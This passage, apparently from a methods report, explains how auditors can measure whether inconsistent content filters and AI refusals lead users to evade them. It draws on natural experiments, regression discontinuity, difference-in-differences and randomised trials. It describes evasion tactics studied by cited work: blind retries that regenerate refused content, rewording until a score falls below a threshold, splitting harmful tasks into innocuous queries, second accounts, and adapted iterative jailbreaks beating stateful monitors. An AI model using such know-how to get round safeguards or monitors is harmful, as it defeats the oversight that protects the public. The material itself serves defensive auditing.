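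Retries can also defeat the purpose of waiting for five blocks before flagging a user. If an innocent user sends a wrongly blocked message five times and the filter never changes its verdict, one error produces five blocks. If everyone did this, the five-block rule would flag 63% of innocent users within their first 100 distinct messages, the same share as a one-block rule. Counting each retry chain as one event prevents this, but then someone who tries 50 times to get one violating request through also counts only once. Reviewers may have to read the messages in long chains to tell such users from innocent ones.

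Another approach is to judge a user's messages together. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on harmful biology and cybersecurity tasks that simulated users had split into harmless-looking questions. Each simulated user sent between 10 and 400 queries. The detector kept the queries that a classifier rated most harmful, up to a limit of 30, and a language model read them together to decide whether the user was harmful.

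The test scored detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5. When the detector judged users instead of single queries, its AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with a smaller, specially trained safety model. False alarms increased considerably when harmful queries made up a small share of a user's traffic. An AUC of 0.86 doesn't show how many innocent users the service would flag, because that depends on the threshold.

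These results support pooling evidence about each user, but they concern people who split up a task rather than retry a blocked message. The test also assumed that the service could trace every query to the right person. A service could instead link queries by similarity, but Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, found that such monitors stopped standard iterative attacks and failed to stop adapted ones.

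It also matters how soon a service detects a harmful user. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) defines time to detection as the number of turns an attacker takes before the monitor flags a harmful one. It is zero if the monitor flags the first harmful turn, and equals the full length of the attack if the monitor never flags it. If a monitor flags one ten-turn attack on the first turn, flags another on the fourth and never flags a third, the times are 0, 3 and 10, an average of 4.3. The paper also reports the share of attacks detected and the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refused something.

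Retry chains need a different starting point, because every one begins with a block and would otherwise have a detection time of zero. The auditor can count the attempts between the first block and the service acting against the user, for example by restricting the account or asking a person to review it. Even then, the average can be misleading. A user who gets a violating message through on the second attempt and stops has a detection time of two, which is shorter than the time of five for a user whom the service catches on the fifth attempt, before any leak. The auditor should therefore also report the share of circumvention chains that the service stopped before the first leak.

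## Using natural experiments to test whether inconsistency causes evasion

A higher evasion rate in the logs among users who received conflicting verdicts would not establish that the conflict caused the evasion. These users send more borderline messages, which are the most likely to receive inconsistent verdicts and are easier to get through anyway. They also try more often. If a filter allows each violating message independently with a probability of 20%, 32% of people who send two will see both verdicts, compared with 89% of people who send ten. The people who send ten would also get more content through, even if none of them noticed a contradiction.

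To isolate the effect of inconsistency, an auditor needs differences in verdicts that are unrelated to the user. An operator can create them by random assignment. Otherwise, the auditor can look for a natural experiment, in which chance or an arbitrary rule decided who got which verdict. That can happen when a language model treats identical prompts differently, when a threshold separates messages with almost equal scores, or when an operator updates a filter in some places before others.

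### Identical prompts with different outcomes

In one set of chat logs, the same prompt appeared word for word in ten conversations. The model refused it nine times and answered it once. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW* ("Refusal Aversion in the Wild"), used such accidental differences to measure whether a refusal makes people stop chatting.

Kireyev studied 15 models in 19 model-dataset pairs, using data from WildChat and from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chats from a public demonstration site. A language model judged whether the first reply in each conversation was a refusal, and the outcome was whether the user then sent another message. Kireyev described the user's first message with a moderation score and an embedding, which is a list of 1,024 numbers representing the message's meaning. The study kept only messages with a moderation score above 0.01, because refusals are concentrated among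 them.

The simplest analysis matches each refused message with an answered one that has a similar embedding and almost the same moderation score, then compares how often the two groups of users continued. Matching on the moderation score alone is not enough, because it pairs equally risky messages about unrelated subjects. For the model Vicuna-33B, refusals cut the share of users who continued by an estimated 33 percentage points when messages were matched on score alone, and by an estimated 13 points when their embeddings also had to be similar.

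Matching discards every message without a close partner, so Kireyev's main estimate uses all the conversations. One statistical model predicts m, the probability that the user would continue after an answer. Another predicts e, the probability of a refusal. With Y equal to 1 if the user continued and 0 otherwise, the estimate for the refused conversations is:

effect of refusal = [Σ refused (Y − m) − Σ answered (Y − m) × e ÷ (1 − e)] ÷ number refused

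The first sum measures how far the refused users fell short of the prediction. The second uses data from users who got an answer to correct the prediction. It gives the most weight to answered messages that the chatbot would usually have refused, since these most resemble the refused ones.

In Kireyev's worked example, one user was refused and left. This user had a predicted 29.3% chance of continuing after an answer, so their leaving adds −0.293 to the total. Another user sent the same prompt, got an answer and also left, despite a predicted 37.1% chance of continuing. That prediction was too high, so with e at 0.497, this user adds 0.367. The two predictions differ because Kireyev trained the models on different parts of the data, so that no model predicted the outcome of a conversation it was trained on.

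This estimator is "doubly robust". In large samples it gives the right answer if either statistical model is right, even if the other is wrong. It still depends on several assumptions:

- **Selection on observables.** Once the analysis accounts for the embedding and moderation score, nothing else affects both the refusal and the user's decision to continue.
- **Overlap.** The chatbot sometimes refuses and sometimes answers each kind of message. Llama 2 13B refused 68% of the risky messages, which left too few answered ones for a precise estimate.
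- **No interference.** What happens in one conversation does not affect the outcome of another.
- **One treatment.** The analysis treats all refusals alike, although short refusals reduced continuation by 16.6 points and long ones by 9.6 for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo.

Kireyev also calculated how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain away each result. This check, developed by Paul Rosenbaum, uses the same discordant pairs as McNemar's test. Suppose that only one user continued in each of 100 matched pairs, and that in 70 of those pairs the user who continued had received an answer. If refusals had no effect and no hidden factor existed, a split this uneven would be very unlikely. But a hidden factor that doubled the odds of refusal for one member of each pair could make the answered user the one who continued in up to two thirds of the pairs. The strength of the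 hidden factor is called Γ (gamma), so Γ is 2 in this case. The 70 to 30 split would stop being statistically significant at a Γ of about 1.6.

Kireyev regards results that hold up to a Γ of 3 as strong and those that fail below 1.5 as suggestive at best. Six of the 13 precisely measured combinations held beyond a Γ of 3 with at least one matching method. The check can't show whether a hidden factor exists.

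In seven of those 13 combinations, a refusal reduced the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. Adjusting for content made a large difference for some models. For Koala-13B, a raw gap of 21 points shrank to 3, because people who send risky prompts are less likely to continue regardless of the reply they get.

The only sizeable positive estimate was for GPT-3.5 Turbo, where refusals seemed to raise continuation by 8.2 points (95% interval −5.9 to 22.2). Wrongly treating each user's conversations as independent would have narrowed the interval to 6.0 to 10.3. Persistent users probably explain the estimate. When Kireyev matched only conversations from different users, the matched estimate fell from 7.0 points to 1.9.

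The messages those users sent support this explanation. After a refusal, 41% of the next messages in the GPT-3.5 Turbo data were blank. A blank message acts as a blind retry because the chatbot generates a new reply. In a spot check, that reply frequently contained what the chatbot had just refused. Of the other messages, 78% repeated or escalated the refused request. Continuing after a refusal can therefore indicate attempted evasion, but RAW's outcome doesn't measure whether the attempt succeeded.

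### Adapting the method to evasion

To study evasion, an auditor would measure whether a user later gets the same violating content through, instead of whether the user sends another message. Reviewers would have to confirm that the blocked and allowed messages both broke the policy and asked for the same thing. The auditor would also have to follow users across conversations, since most of the revised prompts in WildChat appeared in a new conversation.

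The comparison also has to change, because RAW compares a refusal with an answer, whereas a test of inconsistency has to compare mixed verdict histories with uniform ones. Suppose some users each send the same message twice, and chance decides whether the two verdicts agree. The auditor then checks whether, in the following month, each user has a new violating request blocked and later gets it through. The request has to be new because a mixed history already includes a success on the old one. The auditor should count everyone in each group, including users who never send another violating request, because the history may affect who sends one.

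The results might look like this:

| Share who later get a blocked request through | Second verdict: block | Second verdict: allow |
|---|---|---|
| First verdict: block | 10% | 16% |
| First verdict: allow | 13% | 13% |

In the top row, users with a mixed history succeeded six percentage points more often than those with a uniform history, but they also had one block fewer, and that leniency alone may have encouraged them. If only the number of blocks mattered, allowing the second message would have had the same effect in both rows. Averaging across the rows balances the number of blocks. On average, users with mixed histories succeeded 14.5% of the time and those with uniform histories 11.5%, a difference of three percentage points.

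This calculation assumes that people who resend a message after it was blocked respond to leniency the same way as people who resend one after it got through. They may not, since those who were blocked are trying to get past the filter, while the others may only want another reply.

All four groups face the same filter afterwards, so any effect must come from what users do, such as trying more often or choosing better wording. The comparison leaves out leaks from blind retries, which an auditor can measure separately.

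Several of RAW's assumptions are harder to defend in this version, most obviously the assumption of no interference. In the three largest WildChat datasets, 77% to 84% of Kireyev's matched pairs came from the same user. If the outcome is later success, the answered conversation in such a pair may itself be the success that followed the refusal. The auditor therefore has to match different users, whose messages are less alike. Matching different users changed the matched estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo from −11.9 to −27.6 points, although Kireyev warns that the two figures are not directly comparable.

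Hidden differences between users also matter more when users reword the second message, because skilful users will get more mixed histories and succeed more often later. Restricting the analysis to unchanged messages removes this problem but discards most adaptive retries. An operator who has kept the old version of the filter can run each message through it many times to directly measure the message's chance of being blocked, rather than inferring it from the text.

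Overlap may fail altogether. Twitch's AutoMod gave the same verdict every time in the audit described earlier, so its logs would contain no cases where the same message was blocked on one attempt and allowed on another. Where verdicts vary, the results would apply only to people who send the borderline messages that get inconsistent verdicts.

Finally, Kireyev measured only the user's next message because later behavior also depends on what happens in between. Over a month, a user may receive many other verdicts, switch to another model or open a second account. The auditor should not adjust for these events as if they were fixed traits of the user, since the original verdicts may have caused them.

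### Messages on either side of a threshold

Classifier thresholds provide another natural experiment. If a filter deletes comments that score at least 0.80, a comment that scores 0.801 is probably very similar to one that scores 0.799, but only the first is deleted. Comparing what happens to users just above and just below the threshold is called regression discontinuity.

*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) applied this method to 412 million public Facebook comments, written in English by 1.3 million adult users in the United States from June to August 2022. A classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. Facebook hid comments that scored above one threshold, so readers saw them only if they chose to view all comments. It deleted comments that scored above a higher threshold and warned the users who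 posted them.

The score did not fully determine the outcome. User reports could lead Facebook to delete a comment below the threshold, and other systems could spare one above it. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues therefore used a "fuzzy" version of the method, which divides one jump by another:

effect of deletion = jump in later behaviour at the threshold ÷ jump in the probability of deletion at the threshold

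For example, suppose the probability of deletion rises from 20% just below the threshold to 70% just above it, and the average number of later violations per user falls by 0.06. The effect of a deletion is then −0.06 ÷ 0.5, or −0.12 violations. This effect applies only to comments that Facebook would delete just above the threshold but not just below it.

Too few comments lie exactly at the threshold to analyze alone, so Horta Ribeiro and colleagues fitted straight lines to the comments on each side and gave less weight to those further away. A wider range around the threshold provides more data but includes comments that are less alike.

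They took each user's first comment near a threshold and counted how many of the user's later comments Facebook hid or deleted. The table shows the effect of deletion on people without a recent violation, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Outcome | Within 7 days | Within 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Later comments hidden or deleted | −0.117 (−0.151 to −0.084) | −0.192 (−0.291 to −0.092) |
| All later posts and comments | −4.55 (−6.00 to −3.11) | −1.99 (−10.12 to 6.14) |

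Users just below the deletion threshold wrote an average of 13 comments in the first week and had 0.23 comments hidden or deleted. Relative to these averages, deletion halved later interventions and cut activity by about a third. Only the drop in interventions lasted. Among people with one recent violation, whom Facebook also suspended for a day, deletion reduced interventions by 0.277 over 28 days. Hiding a comment had no significant effect on either group.

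These figures compare deletion with hiding, because Facebook normally hid comments just below the deletion threshold. The effect of deletion compared with no action could be larger.

A more serious weakness for a study of evasion is that the outcome counts only the later comments that Facebook caught. That count would fall whether deletion taught users to follow the rules or to get past the classifier. To distinguish the two, an auditor would have to label a sample of the later comments that Facebook allowed.

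The effect on other people in the same thread is some evidence of a real improvement. In threads with up to 20 comments, a deletion reduced later interventions against other participants by 0.88. Facebook did not tell these participants about the deletion, so they received no moderation decision to learn from.

The method also fails if users can keep their comments just below the threshold, for example by rewording them until they score low enough. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues thought this unlikely on Facebook, and they found no suspicious change in the number of comments at the threshold. They also repeated the analysis on users' behaviour before they posted the comment, which its deletion could not have affected, and found no significant difference.

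An auditor studying retry chains can't dismiss this problem, because rewording a message until it passes is the behaviour under study. The last message in a successful chain will often score just below the threshold because the user kept rewording it until it did. The auditor should therefore use the score of the first message in each chain, which the user wrote before receiving any verdict on it.

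Even a perfect study of this kind would measure the effect of being blocked, not the effect of inconsistency. A completely consistent filter also has a threshold, and users on either side of it get different verdicts. If deletion discourages violations, an inconsistent filter might weaken that deterrent, but the Facebook comparison doesn't test this because everyone in it faced an equally consistent classifier.

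An auditor could better isolate the effect of inconsistency by studying the second of two similar messages. Among users whose first message was blocked, those whose second message scores just below the threshold get one block and one pass, while those just above it get two blocks. These groups also differ in their number of blocks, so the auditor needs the same comparison among users whose first message got through to separate the effect of inconsistency from that of an extra block. Users who rewrote their second message after seeing the first verdict may have been aiming below the threshold, so the study should use only pairs in which users sent both messages before seeing a verdict on either.

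### Filter updates that arrive at different times

An update can change the consistency of the filter itself. Suppose an operator replaces a filter in some regions and leaves the old one running elsewhere. An auditor can use difference in differences, which compares the change in the updated regions with the change in the others:

effect = (after − before in updated regions) − (after − before in other regions)

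If the leak rate within ten attempts falls from 14% to 10% in the updated regions and from 15% to 14% elsewhere, the estimated effect of the update is −3 percentage points. This estimate assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the update the average leak rate would have changed by the same amount in both groups, even if they started at different levels.

The best test of inconsistency is an update that changes the flip rate, or the agreement between filters, but leaves the miss rate on first attempts about the same. The auditor can check this by running the same labelled messages through both versions of the filter several times.

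Operators often update one group of regions after another. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, warn that the usual regression for such data can give an estimate with the wrong sign when it uses regions that have already been updated as a comparison. For example, suppose an update reduces leaks by two points in its first month and by another four in its second. If region A gets the update in January and region B gets it in February, leaks fall in February by four points in A and two in B. Using A as the comparison would suggest that the update increased leaks in B by two points.

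To avoid this, Baker and colleagues recommend estimating a separate effect for each group of regions at each date. The auditor takes the change in a group since just before its update and subtracts the change over the same period in regions not yet updated. The auditor can then average these effects.

Similar trends before the update make the comparison more credible, but they can't prove that the trends would have stayed parallel. Baker and colleagues give the example of estimating how expanding public health insurance affected deaths in US counties. None of the differences in trend before the expansion was statistically significant, but the largest from one year to the next was about 4 deaths per 100,000 adults, compared with an estimated effect of −2.6 in the first year. If the trends could have diverged by that much again, the effect could be anywhere from −6.6 to 1.4, even before allowing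 for sampling error. An auditor should report how large a difference in trends would overturn the result.

Users may also react before an update arrives. If the operator announces a stricter filter for March, some people may rush to send violating content in February, which would distort the "before" figure. Baker and colleagues suggest treating the announcement as the start of the change. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) provides a way to check anticipation and parallel trends violations together, including when updates are staggered.

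A staggered rollout can also create inconsistency, because some users may be able to reach both versions of the filter. If people in updated regions start using the old filter in the comparison regions, leaks will rise there and the update will look better than it is. The auditor should link accounts across regions and check whether this switching increases after each update.

### When the users or the policy change too

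Some people may leave a service because its filter becomes stricter, and those who leave may not be typical users. Suppose a service has 200 persistent users, who each have a 30% chance of evading the filter in a given month, and 800 casual users, who each have a 5% chance. The average is 10%. If half the persistent users leave, the average falls to 7.8%, even though the chance is the same for everyone who stayed.

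Departures on this scale are realistic. After Reddit banned about 2,000 forums in 2020, 15.6% of the affected users left, according to *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024). The average toxicity of the remaining users' comments fell by 4.1%, but a small group became much more toxic. An average effect can therefore hide a minority that reacts in the opposite way, which matters here because a minority may be responsible for most evasion.

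The amount of data can also change sharply. *Impact of Stricter Content Moderation on Parler's Users' Discourse* (2023) compared 24.2 million posts from before a policy change on the social network Parler with 9.7 million from after it, and concluded that stricter moderation had reduced abusive content. The later set had 60% fewer posts, so some of that reduction could reflect a change in who was posting or which posts the researchers collected.

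If the logs identify users, the auditor can follow everyone who was active before the update and report how many left in each group. Analyzing only those who stayed can still bias the comparison, because the update may have affected who stayed. *Difference-in-Differences with Sample Selection* (2024) develops methods for cases where researchers follow a fixed set of people but can observe the outcome only for some.

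If the logs don't identify users, the auditor has to compare separate samples from before and after. *Difference-in-Differences with Compositional Changes* (Sant'Anna and Xu, 2023) provides an estimate that allows for changes in the measured characteristics of the people sampled, and a test that compares it with an estimate that assumes no such changes. A large gap between the two suggests that these changes have biased the second estimate, but the test can't detect a change in something the logs don't record, such as users' determination to evade the filter.

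If a policy update bans a new category of content, the number of violations will rise even if people send the same messages. Counting blocked messages has the same flaw, since a new filter blocks different messages. Reviewers should therefore judge messages from before and after the update under one fixed policy, without knowing which filter handled them.

Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026) dealt with a similar problem in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, their study of the 2020 Reddit bans. Removing a forum also removes the hateful comments in it, so they counted only what its users wrote elsewhere. Those comments contained about 20% fewer slurs after the ban, relative to other users' comments. They also compared the affected users' activity with that of people in "placebo" forums, which were similar in size and activity but had not been banned.

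This extra comparison is called a triple difference. McRae (2025) used one in *Vertical Governance of Online Speech* to study a 2022 rule that required apps in Google's Play Store to remove violent threats and misinformation more strictly. The rule affected some of three similar social networks more than others. Threatening content fell sharply on the more affected networks, especially among high-risk users.

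For a filter update, the extra comparison could be a category of content for which the update did not change the filter's behavior. If the update made verdicts on fraud more consistent but did not change those on harassment, the auditor would calculate the difference in differences for each category and subtract the harassment figure from the fraud figure. This removes the effect of a holiday, a news event or a change in the user population if it affected both categories equally.

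Even then, a fall in leaks might come from the filter or from its users. The auditor can resubmit the same blocked messages to both versions to estimate how much of the fall comes from fewer successful blind retries. If leaks fell by three points and the drop in successful blind retries accounts for two, up to one point may come from a change in how often or how skilfully people tried again.

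## Running a randomised test of inconsistent filtering

In a natural experiment, the auditor must wait for chance or an update to vary the verdicts. An operator can instead randomly assign users to systems that differ in consistency, so that the groups of users differ only by chance. The main difficulty is changing the consistency without changing anything else about the system.

An ordinary test of a stricter filter can't isolate the effect of inconsistency, because the share of violating requests that the filter misses also changes. Suppose an old filter misses 10% of violating requests and a new one misses 5%, and each always gives the same verdict on the same request. A trial would show that the new filter halves leaks, even though inconsistency played no part.

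### Three equally strict systems

The trial needs three groups. The control group keeps the current system. In the repeated-verdict group, the system reuses its first verdict on a message whenever the same user sends a near-identical one. In the single-rule group, one fixed rule settles all conflicts between the keyword rule and the classifier in every part of the product.

The repeated-verdict system is exactly as strict as the current one on first attempts, because it changes only what happens afterwards. The single-rule system needs adjusting. Take the earlier example of 300 violating and 300 permitted messages, and suppose the mobile app runs only the keyword rule, the website runs only the classifier, and users choose between them equally often. No simple rule for settling conflicts matches the current error rates:

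| What decides a conflict | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| App or website (current system) | 47% | 12.5% |
| The classifier | 40% | 8% |
| The keyword rule | 53% | 17% |
| Block if either objects | 30% | 22% |
| Block only if both object | 63% | 3% |

One solution is to use the classifier to decide, with one threshold for messages that contain a listed word and another for the rest. The operator can then adjust the two thresholds to match two rates.

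The auditor should match the two systems' block rates separately for violating and permitted first attempts, because systems with similar overall block rates can differ widely in how many violations they catch. If 1% of messages are violations, the current system in this example blocks 12.9% of first attempts. A rule with the same false alarm rate that missed only 30% of violations would block 13.1%, although it would catch far more violations. To match the separate rates, the auditor should run both systems on the same labelled messages before the trial and on fresh ones during it.

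The trial also needs a threshold for how similar two messages must be to count as "near-identical". A user who removes one offensive word from a 20-word message may have complied with the policy, but the new version would count as a repeat under a loose threshold and be blocked again. A strict threshold avoids this, but more reworded retries then get a fresh verdict, so the trial tests little more than the effect of resubmitting a message unchanged.

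In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) used a similar design to study a Chilean ban on selling hake during its breeding season. They randomly assigned groups of market vendors to predictable or unpredictable inspections, with the same number of visits per week. Predictable inspections worked less well, because vendors learned when to sell. More frequent inspections also worked less well, apparently because vendors found the loopholes sooner.

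This suggests that consistent enforcement can help people evade it. But the vendors faced a $200 fine if an inspector caught them, while a blocked user can often try again without penalty. Inspectors also visited only twice a week, while a filter checks every message. Unpredictable enforcement may deter the vendors but encourage blocked users to keep trying, so the trial should test for an effect in either direction.

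The Chilean study also measured illegal sales independently of the inspectors by sending trained "mystery shoppers" to ask for hake. In a filter trial, reviewers can provide a similarly independent measure by labelling a sample of allowed messages.

### Enrolment and outcomes

The operator can run both filters in the background for everyone and enrol each user at the first message that either would block. Many users never send such a message, so enrolling everyone would add people whom the trial can't affect. Enrolling users only when they are actually blocked would put different kinds of people in the two groups, because the single-rule system blocks different messages from the inconsistent one. The main analysis should include everyone enrolled, whether or not they try again.

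The main outcome is the share of enrolled users who evade the filter by getting a violating request through after the system has blocked it, within a set period such as 28 days. The leak rate within k attempts counts these evasions per request instead of per user. It also includes requests that got through on the first attempt, which should be equally common in every group if the matching worked.

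To measure persistence, the auditor should count retries per chain rather than per block. Suppose one user gets through on the first retry, and another fails on three retries and gives up. The first made 1 retry per block and the second only 0.75, although the second was more persistent. Even retries per chain can mislead, because success ends a chain, so users in the repeated-verdict group may retry more often just because they are still blocked. A better comparison is the share of users who retry after the first block in a new chain, before retries in that chain have had different outcomes across the groups.

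The success rate at each attempt shows where the systems differ, but the kinds of users who reach a fifth attempt may differ between the three groups. The auditor should therefore treat these rates as descriptive and base the conclusion on everyone enrolled.

Finally, the auditor should count the permitted requests that never get through. If the current system wrongly blocks 200 requests and 50 of them would pass when resent, a system that repeats its first verdict would keep blocking those 50. An auditor who measured only evasion would miss this and judge the change an improvement.

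### Mechanical and behavioural effects

A more consistent system can reduce evasion in two ways. The same retries may succeed less often, which is the mechanical effect. Users may also retry less, or learn less about what passes, which is the behavioural effect. To separate them, the auditor can replay the control group's messages through the other system:

| Messages | System | Users who evade |
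|---|---|---|
| Sent by the control group | Current | 5.0% |
| Sent by the control group, replayed | Repeated verdict | 4.3% |
| Sent by the repeated-verdict group | Repeated verdict | 4.0% |

The mechanical effect in this example is the difference between the first two rows, −0.7 percentage points. The behavioural effect is the difference between the last two, −0.3 points.

Replaying probably exaggerates the mechanical effect, because the logged chains end when the user succeeds. Of every 10,000 control users, 500 evaded the current system, and 70 of those 500 are blocked in the replay. Some of the 70 would have kept trying. If 30 had got through, the mechanical effect would be only −0.4 points and the behavioural effect −0.6. The auditor can estimate how many would have continued from control users who were still blocked after the same number of attempts, and should report the range.

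Some of the behavioural effect may take weeks to appear, as users learn how the filter behaves. *Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to measure this learning by moving some of the control group to the new system partway through the test. Both the moved users and those who started on the new system then face the same filter. If 4.2% of the moved users and 3.8% of those who started on it evade the filter in the following month, the 0.4-point gap reflects what the two groups had learned before the move.

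They also propose a difference-in-differences method that needs no extra group. With the same total number of users, it is more precise than a three-group design if the correlation between a user's outcomes in the two periods is above 0.25. But it can't distinguish learning from other changes in the effect, such as seasonal ones.

A filter can greatly change what users see without changing how they behave. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two trials on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor, each with 100,000 users. In the second, hiding posts that a classifier rated as toxic cut views of offensive posts by 95% but had no significant effect on how often people visited or what they wrote.

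Grüning and Katsaros suggest that filtering changes little because it is silent, unlike Facebook's deletions, which came with a notice. Their trials can't test this explanation because Nextdoor randomly assigned readers to groups. An offensive post was hidden from readers in the treated group and stayed visible to the control group, whichever group its writer was in. A trial of evasion has to randomly assign the people who write the posts.

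The trial should also give every group the same notices. *Who, Why, and How* (2026), a study of Reddit users after moderators removed their posts, found that their later behaviour varied with the wording of the notice and with whether it came from an automated system. If only the repeated-verdict group saw a message such as "you have already sent this", the trial would test the effect of the message as well as the effect of consistent verdicts.

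### How many users the trial needs

Suppose 5% of control users evade the filter and the auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 4%, at the usual 5% significance level. The number needed in each group is:

users per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.05 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.96] ÷ (0.05 − 0.04)²

This comes to about 6,700. The 1.96 sets the significance level and the 0.84 sets the power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect of this size.

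The formula assumes that users' outcomes are independent. Accounts that share a device or a payment card may belong to one household, whose members tend to behave alike. If the operator assigns linked accounts together, the number needed rises by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (cluster size − 1) × within-cluster correlation

With clusters of three accounts and a correlation of 0.2 within clusters, the design effect is 1.4, so each group needs about 9,400 accounts, or 3,150 clusters. If the linked accounts clearly belong to one person, the auditor can count them as one user and needs only 6,700 users per group.

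Because the trial compares two new systems with the control group, the auditor should also halve the significance level for each comparison. This raises the required sample size to about 8,200 users per group, or 11,400 with clustering.

Detecting the behavioural effect alone takes far more users. Distinguishing 4.3% from 4.0%, as in the replay example, would take about 69,000 users per group, even without clustering. A trial large enough to show that consistency reduces evasion may therefore be much too small to show that users changed their behaviour.

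Adjusting for what users did before the trial can reduce these numbers, but probably not by much. If earlier behaviour correlates at 0.3 with later evasion, the adjustment removes 9% of the variance. In a trial by the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, described in the next section, a similar adjustment removed 94% of the variance in a measure of user retention. But each unit of analysis in that trial combined many users, and such averages are much easier to predict than whether one person will evade a filter.

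### Shared information and multiple accounts

The operator should randomly assign each user to one system. If each message were randomly assigned instead, a user would face all three systems, and the trial itself would create the inconsistency it was meant to study. Even with assignment by user, two friends assigned to different systems may discover that the service treats the same message differently.

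Users may also tell one another which wording gets past the filter. If someone in the control group finds wording that works and a friend in the repeated-verdict group copies it, the friend's result depends on both systems. Such sharing usually makes the difference between the groups look smaller than it is.

Min, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing*, show how large such distortions can be. Kuaishou ran two parallel experiments on changes meant to encourage sharing. The experiments differed only in how it assigned users to groups. When it assigned users individually, 50% of shares stayed within the same group, and the changes appeared to raise sharing by 7.8%. When it assigned clusters of connected users together, 90% stayed within the group, and the estimated increase was 26.6%. The true effect is unknown, but in simulations with a known effect, cluster assignment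 removed 87–89% of the bias. Karrer, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Network experimentation at scale*, describe a similar system at Facebook and two cases in which users' effects on one another were significant.

However, large clusters increase the number of users the trial needs. Kuaishou's clusters had 5,045 users on average. At that size, even a within-cluster correlation of 0.001 would raise the requirement from 6,700 users per group to about 41,000. That would be only eight clusters per group, too few for a reliable comparison, so the trial would have to be larger still. Clusters based on contacts within the service would also miss people who swap advice on an outside forum.

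An operator can check whether users are affecting one another by introducing the new system in stages, for example to 10% of users, then 30%, then 50%. If they are not, the estimated effect should not depend on how many people have the new system. *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation* (2022) provides tests for this that don't require knowing who is connected to whom. The auditor still has to rule out other changes between the stages.

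Accounts that the operator fails to link are harder to deal with. Suppose the repeated-verdict system blocks 50 people, who then switch to second accounts that happen to be in the control group and get through. The trial would record 50 failed evasions under the new system and 50 successful ones under the old, although all 50 people evaded the filter. This error favours the new system, but *The Identity Fragmentation Bias* (Lin and Misra, 2020) shows that recording one person under several identities can bias a result in either direction and even reverse its sign, including in experiments.

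The auditor should therefore assign each person's known linked accounts to the same group before the trial starts, and analyse accounts created later separately. If new accounts are more common among people in the repeated-verdict group, some of the evasion that seems to have stopped has probably moved to those accounts.

### When to stop

The auditor should fix the length of the trial in advance. If someone checks the results five times at equal intervals and stops as soon as one check passes the 5% test, a system with no effect will appear to have one about 14% of the time. Rules for early stopping prevent this by requiring much stronger evidence at early checks. Under the widely used O'Brien–Fleming rule with five checks, stopping at the first check requires a p-value below about 0.000005, and the last check requires one below 0.041.

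Early effects may also fade. In a Microsoft trial described by Sadeghi and colleagues, a new page that appeared after an app update reduced views of the regular page by 5.1% in the first three days. By the third week the reduction was 1.2% and no longer significant. Users of a more consistent filter may give up at first but return later with better wording, so the trial should run for several weeks even if the early results look decisive.

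Stopping for harm needs a different rule. The operator should set limits on serious leaks and wrongful blocks before the trial, and pause any group that exceeds them, without waiting for statistical significance.

### Field trials of feedback to writers

No published trial has used this three-group design, but platforms have tested what people do when a filter flags a message before they post it.

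*Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2022) describes a six-week trial on Twitter in early 2021. When a classifier rated a reply as offensive, users in the treated group saw a prompt that let them edit it, delete it or send it anyway. Twitter randomly assigned 219,052 users to the treated or control group when each first wrote such a reply. Treated users sent an average of 5.80 offensive replies, 6.4% fewer than the control group's 6.20. The prompt did not significantly change their total number of replies.

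People sent 69% of the prompted replies as written, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. Katsaros and colleagues compared 100 of the revised replies with the originals. They judged 37 of the revisions to be less offensive, 60 equally offensive and 3 more offensive. In 27 of the revisions, the writer had kept the offensive wording but disguised or shortened it.

The experiment used the same classifier to select replies for the prompt and to count offensive replies afterwards, so these disguised replies could have gone uncounted. Treated users wrote about 1.94 replies each that were eligible for the prompt. If all the disguised revisions scored below the classifier's threshold, they would account for about 0.12 of the 0.40-reply fall, or nearly 30%. The prompt probably reduced offensive replies, but by less than 6.4% if many disguised ones went uncounted.

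The trial also suggests that users learned from the prompts. The number who wrote at least five eligible replies was 12.9% lower in the treated group (the paper's discussion gives 20%, but its table supports the lower figure). As with Facebook's deletions, users may have become more polite or better at getting past the classifier. Offensive responses from people outside the trial made up 2.9% of all responses to treated users' prompted replies, compared with 3.1% for the control group, which is some evidence that treated users became more polite.

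Because users could send the original reply anyway, they had no need to evade the filter. OpenWeb, a company that runs comment sections for news sites, tested a moderation system that could reject comments. Simon's *OpenWeb tests the impact of “nudges” in online discussions* reports the company's own 2020 study, which covered more than 50,000 users and 400,000 comments. When the system flagged a comment, the writer had one chance to edit it. A writer who posted it unchanged had to accept the system's decision.

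Of the users who got this feedback, 34% edited the comment, 36% posted it anyway and 12% left. The other 18% submitted it again by another route, which Simon describes as testing the feature. This is the most direct evidence in any of these trials that people probe a filter after it flags what they wrote. It can't show whether inconsistency encouraged them, because they were testing the feedback itself.

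About 54% of the people who edited their comments avoided automatic rejection. OpenWeb sorted hundreds of edited comments into categories and found that some writers had tricked the system, but it did not publish how many. The 54% therefore includes both people who complied and people who evaded the filter. OpenWeb's head of product describes the number of such attempts as "not as much as we thought" in *Posting Content and Comments*, ADL's guide to reducing online hate. OpenWeb sells the feature and published no confidence intervals, so its figures are weaker evidence than Twitter's. ADL recommends limiting how many times users can edit and making them wait before they try again.

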